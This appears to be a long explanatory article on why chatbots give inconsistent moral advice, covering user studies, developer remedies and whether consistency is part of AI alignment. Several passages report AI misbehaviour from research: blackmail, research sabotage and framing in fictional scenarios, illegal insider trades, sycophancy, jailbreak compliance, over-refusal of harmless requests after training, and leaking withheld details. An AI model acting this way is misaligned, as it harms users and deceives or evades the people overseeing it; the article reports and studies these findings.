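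The researchers recruited 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants ranked eight ways of using a chatbot by how often they thought they used each one, then let a program classify their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use, while random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. The group ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral judgment second, but it was second to last in their messages. They ranked asking the chatbot to make a decision third, but it was the most frequent use in their messages.

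Some of this mismatch could come from errors by the program. When two researchers checked a sample of messages, they agreed with the program's labels 72% and 74% of the time. Participants may also have understood the categories differently. But 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis of their chats as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise.

Among personal questions from the same person, the odds that a message was a request for a judgment or decision rose by about 40% a year. Such requests did not clearly increase as a share of all messages. The participants were not typical users, since each had at least 50 past conversations and was willing to upload them.

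People also seem to ask an AI for judgments more readily than they ask another person. In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner described as either an AI or a human. About 20% of messages to the "AI" were oracle requests, compared with 11% of messages to the "human". Both partners were language models, but the one posing as a human had different instructions, so its behaviour could explain part of the gap.

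When the researchers asked the 52 people who shared their chats how a chatbot should respond to personal questions, only 6 leaned towards being told what to do. The rest wanted help reaching their own conclusion or an equal balance of the two. After seeing their results, 19 said they intended to rely less on chatbots to tell them what to do, but the study did not follow up to see whether they did.

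### What users can do about it

Telling people that advice comes from an AI is the simplest proposed remedy, and in most experiments it has done little to reduce the advice's influence. This is unsurprising because most chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI. However, they don't know how often it would give the opposite advice. Researchers could easily add a notice with this information, such as "This chatbot reached a different verdict in 3 of 10 runs", to the experiment on moral contradictions.

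Teaching people how language models work has more support, though the effect is small. Before the factual questions, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented models as machines and explained how they generate text. Viewers agreed with inconsistent responses 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the whole sample, but overall they relied on the model about as much as people who saw no video. The video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions they could see, which would not help someone who sees only one answer.

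The machine version of the videos may also have a drawback, since people who watched it in an earlier study felt more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee that people expect inconsistency. Most participants in the study by Swoopes and colleagues came from computer science programmes, and one was still surprised by how often the model changed its answer to the logic puzzle.

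Users can also ask a chatbot to argue against its own answer. Kim and colleagues tried something similar with 16 people, who answered factual questions using ChatGPT and then answered them again after using follow-up prompts. The suggested prompts included "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People kept their first answer in 44 of 47 cases. Most first answers were already correct, but at least 11 were wrong, and people corrected three of those. Participants could choose from many prompts, so the study can't show how well this one works.

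In moral cases, asking for the opposite argument could have a much stronger effect. About a third of the people in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after reading ChatGPT's argument against that judgment. The request may therefore replace one persuasive answer with another, especially if the user stops reading after the second. It also doesn't show how often the model would reach each verdict. A model can argue fluently for a verdict that it would reach in one run out of a hundred, and that argument may look much like one for a verdict that it reaches half the time.

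It may be better to ask for help thinking the problem through. When Cheng and colleagues added a note to prompts saying that the user wanted to work the matter out themselves, models gave fewer direct judgments and decisions. Users might not like the change. When people compared ordinary answers with less directive ones from models the researchers had retrained, they chose the less directive answer 46% of the time.

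Users can only get an idea of how often the verdict changes by asking the same question in several new conversations. They should decide in advance how many times to ask, and count every answer. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop when they get the verdict they want. If a model tells Maya she did nothing wrong in only 10% of conversations, she still has about a 65% chance of hearing it at least once in ten.

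## Ways to make moral advice steadier

Users can only ask a question again, but developers can change the chatbot. They can make its choice of words less random, combine its answers from several runs into one, retrain the model, or have it set out both sides instead of judging. These methods reduce different kinds of variation, and some increase another kind.

### Lowering the temperature

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely word, removes most of the resampling variance without extra computation. If the model gives "understandable" a 70% probability and "unfair" 30%, nearly everyone who types Maya's exact words will read that cancelling was understandable. Rounding still causes a few exceptions.

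Setting the temperature to 0 makes the verdict repeatable but no less arbitrary. Out of a thousand people, about 300 would previously have been advised to apologise, and they now get the opposite advice although the reasons on each side are the same. A model's behaviour at 0 can also be a poor guide to what it usually does at a normal temperature, as DeepSeek V3.1's illegal trades showed.

A low temperature can also increase wording sensitivity. Suppose Maya rephrases her question and the probability of "understandable" falls from 55% to 45%. At a temperature of 1, the rate of "not wrong" verdicts falls by 10 percentage points. At 0.5 it falls by about 20 points, and at 0 it falls by 100, because the most likely word changes from "understandable" to "unfair". A developer who tested the chatbot by repeating one prompt would see more consistent answers at low temperatures but miss the increased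 sensitivity to wording.

### Taking a vote

A developer can also have the software run the same question several times in the background, count the verdicts and show the user an answer that reaches the most common one. If there are two possible verdicts and the usual one appears in a share p of runs, the majority of five runs gives the usual verdict with probability:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

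At a rate of 70%, this is about 84%. Voting does nothing for an even split, and very little for a nearly even one:

| Usual verdict's share of single runs | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If the model took the majority verdict from five runs, two people who sent Maya's exact words would get opposite verdicts 27% of the time instead of 42%. This takes five times as much computing. The software also has to extract a verdict from each free-text answer, and mistakes at that step make the vote less reliable. If the verdicts split 55/45, it would take about 270 runs to get the more common verdict 95% of the time.

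Voting on a single wording, like lowering the temperature, can widen the gap between wordings. In the earlier example, one version of Maya's question got the answer "not wrong" 70% of the time and another got it 40% of the time. With five-run votes, those rates become 84% and 32%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 52.

The developer can avoid this by having the software paraphrase the question, run each version once and take the majority answer. For the shopper with too much change, five runs of her odd fifth paraphrase would produce a majority for "yes" less than 1% of the time. One run of each of the five paraphrases would produce it about 95% of the time, whichever version she had typed. But the paraphrases have to keep every relevant fact, or the model will answer a slightly different question. Voting also can't correct a bias that all the wordings share, such as a model's tendency to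 answer "no" to almost everything.

### Training the model to ignore irrelevant cues

Retraining can reduce wording sensitivity more directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods to train models to respond to a prompt as if an irrelevant part of it were missing.

One method trains a model to give the same answer when a cue, such as the user's opinion, is added to a question. Researchers first ask the model the plain question, such as a multiple-choice arithmetic problem, and record its answer. They then add the cue, such as the user saying that they like answer A, and train the model to give the recorded answer to the longer prompt. No one has to write the target answers, because they come from the model itself.

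The second method matches activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the closing text that both prompts share. If the loss reached zero, the model would process that text as though the cue weren't there.

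To measure sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues had users suggest wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table shows how often each model avoided going along with the suggestion:

| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
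| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

The four smaller open models improved by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least room to improve and gained at most 3 points. Matching answers raised or lowered accuracy on the ordinary exam by less than 2 points, while matching activations lowered it by about 2.5 points in two of the five models.

The same methods had worse side effects when the researchers used them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. On one test, matching answers cut the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash complied from 68% to 3%. But the model also became warier of harmless requests that look harmful, and the share it answered in one set of these fell from 98% to 73%. A model can therefore learn to disregard more than its developers intended. Ordinary requests would be less affected, and Irpan and colleagues expect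 that adding examples of acceptable requests to the training would fix the problem.

None of these experiments used moral dilemmas. MMLU includes some ethics questions, but each has a single answer marked correct, and the paper doesn't report results on them separately. The sycophancy results are encouraging for quarrels like Maya's, where one party tells the chatbot their opinion of the case, but they don't show how the same methods would affect a contested verdict.

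Moral questions would be harder to train on, because someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. A user's preference for answer A doesn't change the correct answer to a sum. In a quarrel, "I don't think I did anything wrong" probably shouldn't change the verdict much, but "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way" perhaps should. There may also be no single neutral wording for the model to learn from. If two equally neutral paraphrases of Maya's question produce different verdict distributions, the developer has to choose between them.

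This training could succeed and still leave resampling variance unchanged. Suppose the developer collects many answers to Maya's first wording, 70% of which are "not wrong", and trains the model to give those answers to the second wording too. The model will learn to answer "not wrong" about 70% of the time for both wordings, so two runs will still disagree about 42% of the time. The developer could reduce both kinds of variation by keeping only the answers with the majority verdict, but would then be deciding the case for every user.

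Libert and colleagues recommend this kind of training for models whose verdicts change with paraphrasing, but only if the model has an underlying policy that irrelevant wording obscures. If there is no such policy and the verdict depends on the surface of the text, they think training on outputs cannot be enough, and developers would have to restrict where and how they use the model. Their data fit both possibilities. They also warn against using their own scores as a training target, since a model might raise them by following rigid rules.

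Sycophancy may be the easiest form of inconsistency to train away, because researchers already have public tests for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten known problems, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But an agent can only improve what a benchmark measures, and a benchmark for moral advice would need to distinguish inconsistency from appropriate responses to new facts.

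### Written principles

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists that version's defaults, which include taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, expressing uncertainty and not being sycophantic. Another is that no topic is off limits, within certain safety rules, so a model that refused to discuss abortion or assisted dying would not be following it.

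Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones.

Principles like these mostly govern how a model discusses a moral question. They could reduce the variation that comes from who is asking, since a model that isn't sycophantic should give Maya and her sister much the same advice. But they don't settle whether a promise to babysit outweighs a rare concert, so a model could be objective and candid about its uncertainty in two runs and still favor the promise in one and the concert in the other.

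More specific principles would leave less room for inconsistent advice, but they would also give the developer more influence over what people think. When Lyu and colleagues gave one version of GPT-4o duty-based principles and another utilitarian ones, each version moved its users towards its own principles. A company that did the same with a popular chatbot could get steadier verdicts, but it could also push millions of people towards the same principles.

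A written principle also has no effect unless the model acts on it in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with more data.

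Another set of examples, made up of moral advice, worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. Before using the answers for training, the researchers had Claude rewrite them to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than models trained on scenarios resembling the test.

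In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training.

This is good evidence that explaining reasons can change a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It is only indirect evidence about steadier advice, because Kutasov and colleagues measured what the model did, not whether it would give two users the same advice. The test scenarios also have a clear right answer, so lowering the average misbehaviour rate from 22% towards zero makes a model both better behaved and more consistent. Maya's question has no agreed rate to aim for. Training could teach the model to weigh promises and fair notice more carefully and still leave its answers split 70/30.

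Anthropic's researchers have also become less optimistic about how widely such training generalizes, or at least put more weight on its failures. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a test improved the test score but not the results of the separate audit. Their better methods generalized further, but they did not show that these methods generalize to every situation. A developer who wants steady advice about family quarrels should therefore test the model on family quarrels, with several runs and several wordings, even if it does well on published dilemmas.

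### Declining to judge and giving both sides

A chatbot can avoid giving opposite verdicts by giving none. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports that ChatGPT began to recognise the trolley problem reliably and stopped arguing for or against sacrificing one person to save five.

The trolley problem is unusually easy to handle this way because nearly every version has the same recognizable features, the training data includes many discussions of it, and developers can train on it directly.

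Everyday dilemmas have no such markers, and users may not present them as moral questions. Maya might write, "Help me text my sister that I can't babysit on Saturday." One run could produce a breezy message saying that something has come up. Another could produce an apology that mentions the concert and offers to help find a sitter. Each message reflects a view of what Maya owes her sister, but a chatbot trained to decline moral questions might treat the request only as a writing task. The same could happen if someone asked for an advert to sell the laptop they had promised to their uncle for $300.

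Krügel and colleagues point out that chatbots may fail to recognise moral dilemmas, and that everyday decisions contain so many of them that a chatbot which always declined would be "fairly useless". Recognising dilemmas only some of the time also adds inconsistency. If a model declines in 80% of runs and gives a verdict in the rest, or declines only when the user includes the word "wrong", whether the user gets a verdict depends on chance or wording.

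Setting out both sides is more helpful than refusing. It also suits a close call, because the user sees the considerations behind the less likely verdict. But the answer takes longer to read and leaves Maya with the decision she wanted help with. Answers may also still vary in which side they stress, and a count of verdicts would miss this. Some questions also aren't close. A user who plans to trade on inside information needs to hear that it is wrong, without an equally long case in favour.

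A developer could combine this method with voting, so that the chatbot gives a verdict only when its runs mostly agree. Libert and colleagues suggest something similar when they recommend deferring consistently over giving verdicts that vary by chance. For example, the software could run each question ten times, give a verdict if at least nine runs agree, and otherwise set out both sides. Users would then get a verdict 2% of the time with an even split, 15% with Maya's 70/30 split, and 91% with a 95/5 split. This would take ten times as much computing, and the runs would need to paraphrase the question differently to detect sensitivity to wording. Cases near the cut-off would still be unpredictable. With an 85/15 split, 54% of users would get a verdict and the other 46% would get both sides.

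## Whether consistency should count as part of alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, norms or values. Making a model's moral verdicts more consistent takes more computing power, lengthens its answers or increases its influence over users, so developers need to know how much consistency matters. An inconsistent chatbot might be merely unreliable, or it might be misaligned. Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that a model must be consistent before anyone can align it with anything.

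### The arguments for consistency

The most familiar argument is that like cases should be treated alike. If two situations don't differ in any morally relevant way, the same judgment is correct for both. When two people send a chatbot exactly the same words, the model has no information that distinguishes their problems. So if it tells one that she was wrong and the other that she wasn't, at least one verdict is mistaken. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that the main schools of moral philosophy all accept this principle in some form. Followers of Kant look for principles that could apply to everyone, consequentialists need a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethicists value integrity.

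The argument assumes that there is a correct verdict. Maya's decision to cancel on her sister may be such a close call that neither "wrong" nor "not wrong" is clearly right. In that case both verdicts are overconfident, and the chatbot has misled both people instead of one. The argument is also weaker when someone asks for a suggestion rather than a judgment. If Maya could apologise equally well by phone or in person, a chatbot harms no one by recommending a call to some people and a visit to others.

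Another argument, that an adviser whose verdict depends on chance gives no reason to follow it, holds only if chance alone decides. A partly random verdict is less informative but can still be useful. Suppose a chatbot tells users they were wrong in 70% of runs when they were, and in 30% of runs when they weren't. If Maya thinks she is equally likely to have been right or wrong, hearing "wrong" should raise her estimate that she was wrong to 70%. She would learn just as much from a friend who never changes his mind and is right about 70% of the quarrels where she was wrong and 70% of those where she wasn't. But Maya can't tell from one answer how much chance affected it.

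The stable-policy argument comes from Libert and colleagues. They define a policy as a function from situations to verdicts, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An alignment target, whether it consists of values, principles or instructions, specifies which policy a system should have.
2. To follow a target, a system must reach the same verdict when the features that matter to the target stay the same, and a different one when they change decisively.
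3. Current models' verdicts often depend on wording that matters to no plausible target.
4. So current models can't reliably follow any target.

This argument is appealing because it avoids the question of whose values an AI system should follow. People disagree about that, but a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that paraphrasing a question shouldn't reverse the answer. Libert and colleagues therefore call consistency a floor for alignment, which a system has to reach before anyone can judge its values. Nokhiz and colleagues similarly describe coherence as a prerequisite for alignment, and warn that without it alignment becomes a moving target.

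Consistency also matters in practice because developers judge whether a model is aligned from samples of its behaviour. If its verdicts depend on incidental wording, good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how it will behave once people describe their problems in their own words.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Consistency can also help researchers find out why a model gives the answers it does. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

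The difference is hard to see from ordinary tests, because models have learned from text that includes the standard dilemmas and what people have written about them. Haas and colleagues want researchers to write new questions, ask them in several wordings and formats, and vary both details that should matter and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when it is part of planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model would change its verdict because of the party but not because of the day.

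A model that fails the Monday test is responding to something other than the relevant considerations. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model can give a memorised answer every time. ChatGPT gave very consistent answers to the trolley problem once it had learned to recognise it, but we can infer little from that about how it would handle Maya's quarrel.

Variation between runs of the same prompt is weaker evidence of incompetence than variation between wordings, because in a close case a model could weigh the right considerations and still reach either verdict. But if changing "cancelled" to "couldn't babysit" reverses the verdict, the model has responded to an irrelevant difference in wording.

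Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A model that reached the right verdicts for the wrong reasons might qualify under this definition but not under that of Haas and colleagues. In practice the two approaches overlap, because Kilov and colleagues also score how well a model identifies and weighs the morally relevant features of a case. According to Libert and colleagues, Kilov's team found that models have trouble separating these features from irrelevant detail.

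### Can an unstable model be aligned at all?

Libert and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their results. They suggest that agents based on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". If that were true, it would be pointless to ask whether one of these agents has good values.

The evidence comes from three simulated jobs. Three scenarios can refute the claim that a model is coherent everywhere, since one clear failure is enough, but they can't show how often a model is incoherent or that it has no stable policy anywhere. Testing nine models doesn't help much, since all nine faced the same three situations. The dilemmas were also close calls under time pressure, where wording is likely to matter most. The researchers acknowledge that three scenarios are a small sample and say that their scores illustrate a method.

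Four of the nine models were almost perfectly coherent in the chemical spill scenario, so it makes sense to ask whether their policy there is a good one. GPT-5.4 was erratic when the financial data scenario was ambiguous, but it picked the right option almost every time when everyone involved agreed. That behavior would have satisfied a company that mainly wanted the model to respect such agreement.

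Alignment also seems to come in degrees. When Libert and colleagues tested models on insider trading, Mistral Small 3.2 made the illegal trade in well over half of its runs and Claude 4 Sonnet never did. Claude was clearly better aligned with the law in that test, even if it had only learned to recognise the scenario. People also often reverse their moral judgments within a week, but few would conclude that moral standards don't apply to people.

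Another problem is that a system can have a stable policy without always giving the same verdict. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, a policy can assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one. Libert and colleagues accept that every system has at least a verdict distribution for each situation, but argue that following principles or values takes more. A model that splits 70/30 between two verdicts on Maya's case, however she words it, would score perfectly on stability and lose points only on decisiveness, which is low whenever the verdict is hard to predict.

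Some reasonable targets require unpredictable choices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and a hospital wants its AI system to choose between them by lottery. A system that followed this policy exactly would score 0 for decisiveness, and therefore 0 overall. So decisiveness can't be a precondition for following every target.

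This doesn't justify the 70/30 split in Maya's case. Broome also thinks that people with unequal claims should get unequal chances, but Hedden and Raghavan note that he gives no argument for this, and they suggest that fairness may just favour the strongest claim. A lottery also divides the chance of getting something that only one person can have, whereas a model can tell a thousand people in Maya's position "You did nothing wrong" without depriving anyone else of that answer. And patients in a fair lottery would know that there had been one, while Maya doesn't know that her verdict was partly luck.

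A stable distribution can therefore be a policy, but someone still has to justify choosing that distribution. The defence also covers only variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. When paraphrasing the prompt changes how often a model gives a verdict by 99 percentage points, there is no stable distribution to defend. The evidence supports the claim that some models can't reliably follow a target in some situations, which is a serious problem for anyone who deploys them there, but it doesn't show that the concept of alignment can't apply to them.

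### Consistently wrong

An obvious objection is that a model can be consistent and wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide a useful way to describe this. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The share of error that comes from variance is called *error-incoherence*.

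Suppose the shopper who got £20 too much change ought to return it. If a "yes" scores 1, a "no" scores 0, and p is the share of runs that produce a "yes", then the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they add up to 1 − p, the share of wrong answers.

| "Yes" rate | Wrong answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
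| 10% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The most consistent model in the table always tells her to keep the money. The other two have the same variance, even though one is nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong, so a test that only compared each model's answers with one another could not distinguish them.

Making answers more consistent can therefore do harm. Taking the majority verdict from five runs would cut the error rate of the model in the top row from 10% to about 1%, but it would raise the error rate of the model below it from 90% to about 99%. Instead of taking a vote, Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, gave to each option on difficult science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same.

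Consistent failures may be more dangerous than inconsistent ones, so making an AI system with bad aims more consistent could make things worse. A powerful system that steadily pursued the wrong goal could do great damage, while one that failed unpredictably would cause something more like industrial accidents. In experiments with several models from 2025, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

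A good reply to the claim that consistency is useless is that it is only supposed to be necessary for alignment, not sufficient. Similarly, a model that understands its instructions can use that understanding badly, but no one could align a model that didn't understand them. This reply also means that a company shouldn't present a high consistency score as evidence of good values. For contested questions like Maya's, researchers can measure the variance in a model's answers but not their bias, because bias is only defined relative to a correct answer.

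### Rigid rules

Developers might also make a model more consistent by making it less thoughtful. Libert and colleagues admit that the easiest way for a model to score well on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness may be to hold a firm preference. They therefore warn against training on their scores, although they don't know whether doing so would make models rigid.

A chatbot that always told people to keep their promises would do very well on all three. Suppose researchers made Maya's reason for cancelling steadily more serious, from a concert to a job interview to a parent in intensive care. The chatbot would say "keep your promise" every time, and it would score perfectly on monotonicity because its verdict never moved back and forth.

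Libert and colleagues' remaining score, Pareto viability, should detect some of this, and it was lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the model kept giving a customer details that everyone agreed it should withhold. But the score only covers cases where everyone involved wants the same thing, so it might not apply to Maya. Her sister might still want a babysitter, even if nearly anyone else would tell Maya to go to the hospital.

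A better answer is to test for both kinds of mistake. For every set of paraphrases that should not change the verdict, researchers could add new facts that should, and report how often the model gets each wrong. A rigid chatbot would do well on the first and badly on the second. This requires people to agree on some clear cases, so the test would rely on more moral assumptions than Libert and colleagues wanted. That seems acceptable, because hardly anyone thinks a concert and a dying parent are equally good reasons to cancel.

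### Uncertainty and disagreement

A model's answers may vary because the question is hard and people disagree about it. If 70% of people think Maya did nothing wrong, a chatbot that says so 70% of the time might seem to represent people's views better than one that always sides with the majority.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this *distributional pluralism*. A model has it, relative to some group of people, if for every question x and answer y:

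P(model answers y to x) = share of the group that would answer y to x

Sorensen and colleagues propose this mainly for research, such as simulating a population or trying out a survey before giving it to real people. A model that always gave the majority answer would be useless for those purposes. They also report evidence that standard alignment training may reduce this kind of pluralism.

Advice is different, because each user normally sees only one answer. Maya would get the opinion of one randomly chosen person, in the same assured tone whoever that person was. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that someone has to decide which population the model should match, and that the model will often give a harmful opinion if that opinion is common.

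For advice, they recommend *Overton pluralism* instead, which means presenting all the reasonable answers in one response. One reason they give is Krügel and colleagues' finding that inconsistent advice influences people. A chatbot could tell Maya every time that most people would forgive her for cancelling, that a sizeable minority would not, and why. Each answer would then show her the disagreement, rather than different people getting conflicting answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this, without a separate model to combine the views.

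This approach requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and listing a fringe view beside a widely held one can make them look equally respectable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but they note that models have struggled with this.

The same reply applies to uncertainty. If a model estimates a 70% chance that Maya did nothing wrong, it can tell every user that she probably did nothing wrong but that this is uncertain, instead of telling 30% of them that she did something wrong.

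We also have little reason to think that a model's random variation matches human disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the distributions of models' and people's judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The distributions matched less well on dilemmas that people disagreed about more, which are presumably the ones where users most need advice. So even someone who wanted a chatbot to reflect the range of human opinion couldn't rely on its inconsistency to do that.

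### Changes that matter

Context should sometimes change the verdict. If Maya adds that her sister has cancelled on her three times this year, a chatbot that becomes more sympathetic isn't being inconsistent. Defenders of consistency agree, since they ask for the same verdict only when the relevant facts stay the same.

It is difficult to decide which facts are relevant, because moral disagreements are often about exactly that. A utilitarian may think Maya's promise is irrelevant as long as someone else can look after the children, while a Kantian may think it matters most. If a model changes its verdict when the promise is left out, the utilitarian might consider the change inconsistent and the Kantian might consider it good judgment.

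Libert and colleagues avoid most of this problem because whether a customer "turned down" an upgrade or "refused" it makes no difference under any serious moral theory. Their method therefore needs few moral assumptions for paraphrases, but it needs more when researchers change the tone, the order of events or the identity of the people involved. A finding that a model is inconsistent in one of these ways depends on the judgment that the change shouldn't have mattered.

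### If everyone gets the same advice

So far, the question has been whether each user gets good advice. But a popular chatbot also affects what large groups of people think, and consistency has a drawback at that scale.

In the first experiment on ChatGPT's influence, 63% of people approved of pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five after advice in favour, and 25% did after advice against. If a share p of the chatbot's answers favours pushing, the expected approval rate is:

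approval = 63p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 38p percent

| Share of answers in favour of pushing | People who approve |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 45% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 55% | 45.9% |
| 100% | 63% |

When the two kinds of advice are evenly split, 44% approve. The judgments of people who can be swayed are arbitrary, but the population's overall approval rate is quite predictable because the two kinds of advice have opposite effects.

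Suppose the developer makes the chatbot give its more common verdict every time. If 55% of its answers had favoured pushing, approval would rise from 45.9% to 63%. If 45% had, it would fall from 42.1% to 25%. A small difference between two versions of a model would then change overall approval by 38 percentage points, instead of less than 4. The advice users get would no longer depend on chance, but everyone who can be swayed would be swayed the same way, perhaps by a slight lean that the developer never noticed or intended.

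These figures are based on the assumptions that everyone uses the same chatbot, reads one answer, and doesn't discuss it with anyone who got the other. They also depend on people reacting to a consistent chatbot as they did to a single screenshot, although people might trust it more if they knew it was consistent. The figures cover only the participants who could recall the advice. If the others ignored it, the true gap might be nearer 16 points than 38, and making the 55/45 chatbot consistent would raise approval by about 7 points instead of 17. Finally, saying in a survey that one approves of pushing a stranger is very different from doing it.

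Critics of automated hiring have raised a similar worry. As *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) explains, Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary hiring decision is not in itself a moral problem but may become one when a whole sector standardises on the same decisions. Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger, because with 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones.

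That defence doesn't apply to moral advice, because the number of people who will be told they were right isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that such cases differ, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. In the bridge example, the share of people who approve isn't fixed either, and can rise from 25% to 63%.

They give more weight to the worry that people who all rely on one source will stop exploring. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options and learned from the results. When everyone shared the same information, the group failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups learned independently. Something similar might happen with moral views if a chatbot steered everyone away from an opinion that later turned out to be right. But moral mistakes are rarely as easy to detect as a bad result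 in a simulation, so the comparison is loose.

Hidden randomness is still not a good solution. People can get a variety of views from different chatbots, from a single chatbot that sets out several positions, or from other people, and in each case they can see that the views differ. But the bridge example shows that more consistent verdicts are not automatically better, and that the developer of a very consistent chatbot has more reason to check which way it leans.

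### How much consistency to ask for

"Consistency" covers several requirements, and the arguments support some of them much better than others.

| Requirement | What would break it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on the same prompt | Two people send Maya's exact words and hear opposite verdicts | Strong, with exceptions for fair lotteries |
| Same verdict when the facts are reworded | "I cancelled on my sister" and "I told my sister I couldn't babysit after all" get opposite verdicts | Strongest |
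| Same principle across cases | The chatbot lets Maya break a promise for a concert, but tells someone else to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop | Weak in general |
| Same answer whoever asks | The chatbot tells Maya that she was free to cancel, and tells her sister that Maya let her down | Strong for blame, weak for advice on what to do |

The argument that like cases should be treated alike applies directly to identical prompts, because the model has no information that could justify different verdicts. The exceptions are cases where chance is a fair way to choose and the people affected know the choice is random.

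The requirement that a model give the same verdict when the same facts are reworded has the best support. The like-cases argument, the stable-policy argument and the distinction between performance and competence all favour it, and the defence of randomness doesn't cover a model whose distribution of verdicts changes with the phrasing. This requirement also matters more to users than consistency across identical prompts, because two users rarely send the same words. It applies only when the rewording doesn't change the facts, which is easy to check for a paraphrase but harder for a change of tone or perspective.

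Requiring the same principle across different cases is a much stronger demand. Breaking a promise to a sister is like breaking one to an uncle in some ways and different in others, and the like-cases argument doesn't establish which differences matter. Some philosophers doubt that morality consists of general principles at all. The stable-policy argument supports this requirement only if the target is itself a principle. For example, if a company says its chatbot will always put promises first, the chatbot fails when it excuses Maya from hers.

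A company might instead want its chatbot to help people apply their own values, which Sorensen and colleagues call *steerable pluralism*. Such a chatbot could rightly give a devout Catholic and a committed utilitarian different advice about the same problem. Nokhiz and colleagues compared only answers about the same scenario, so the contradictions they found don't show whether a model applies a principle consistently across cases.

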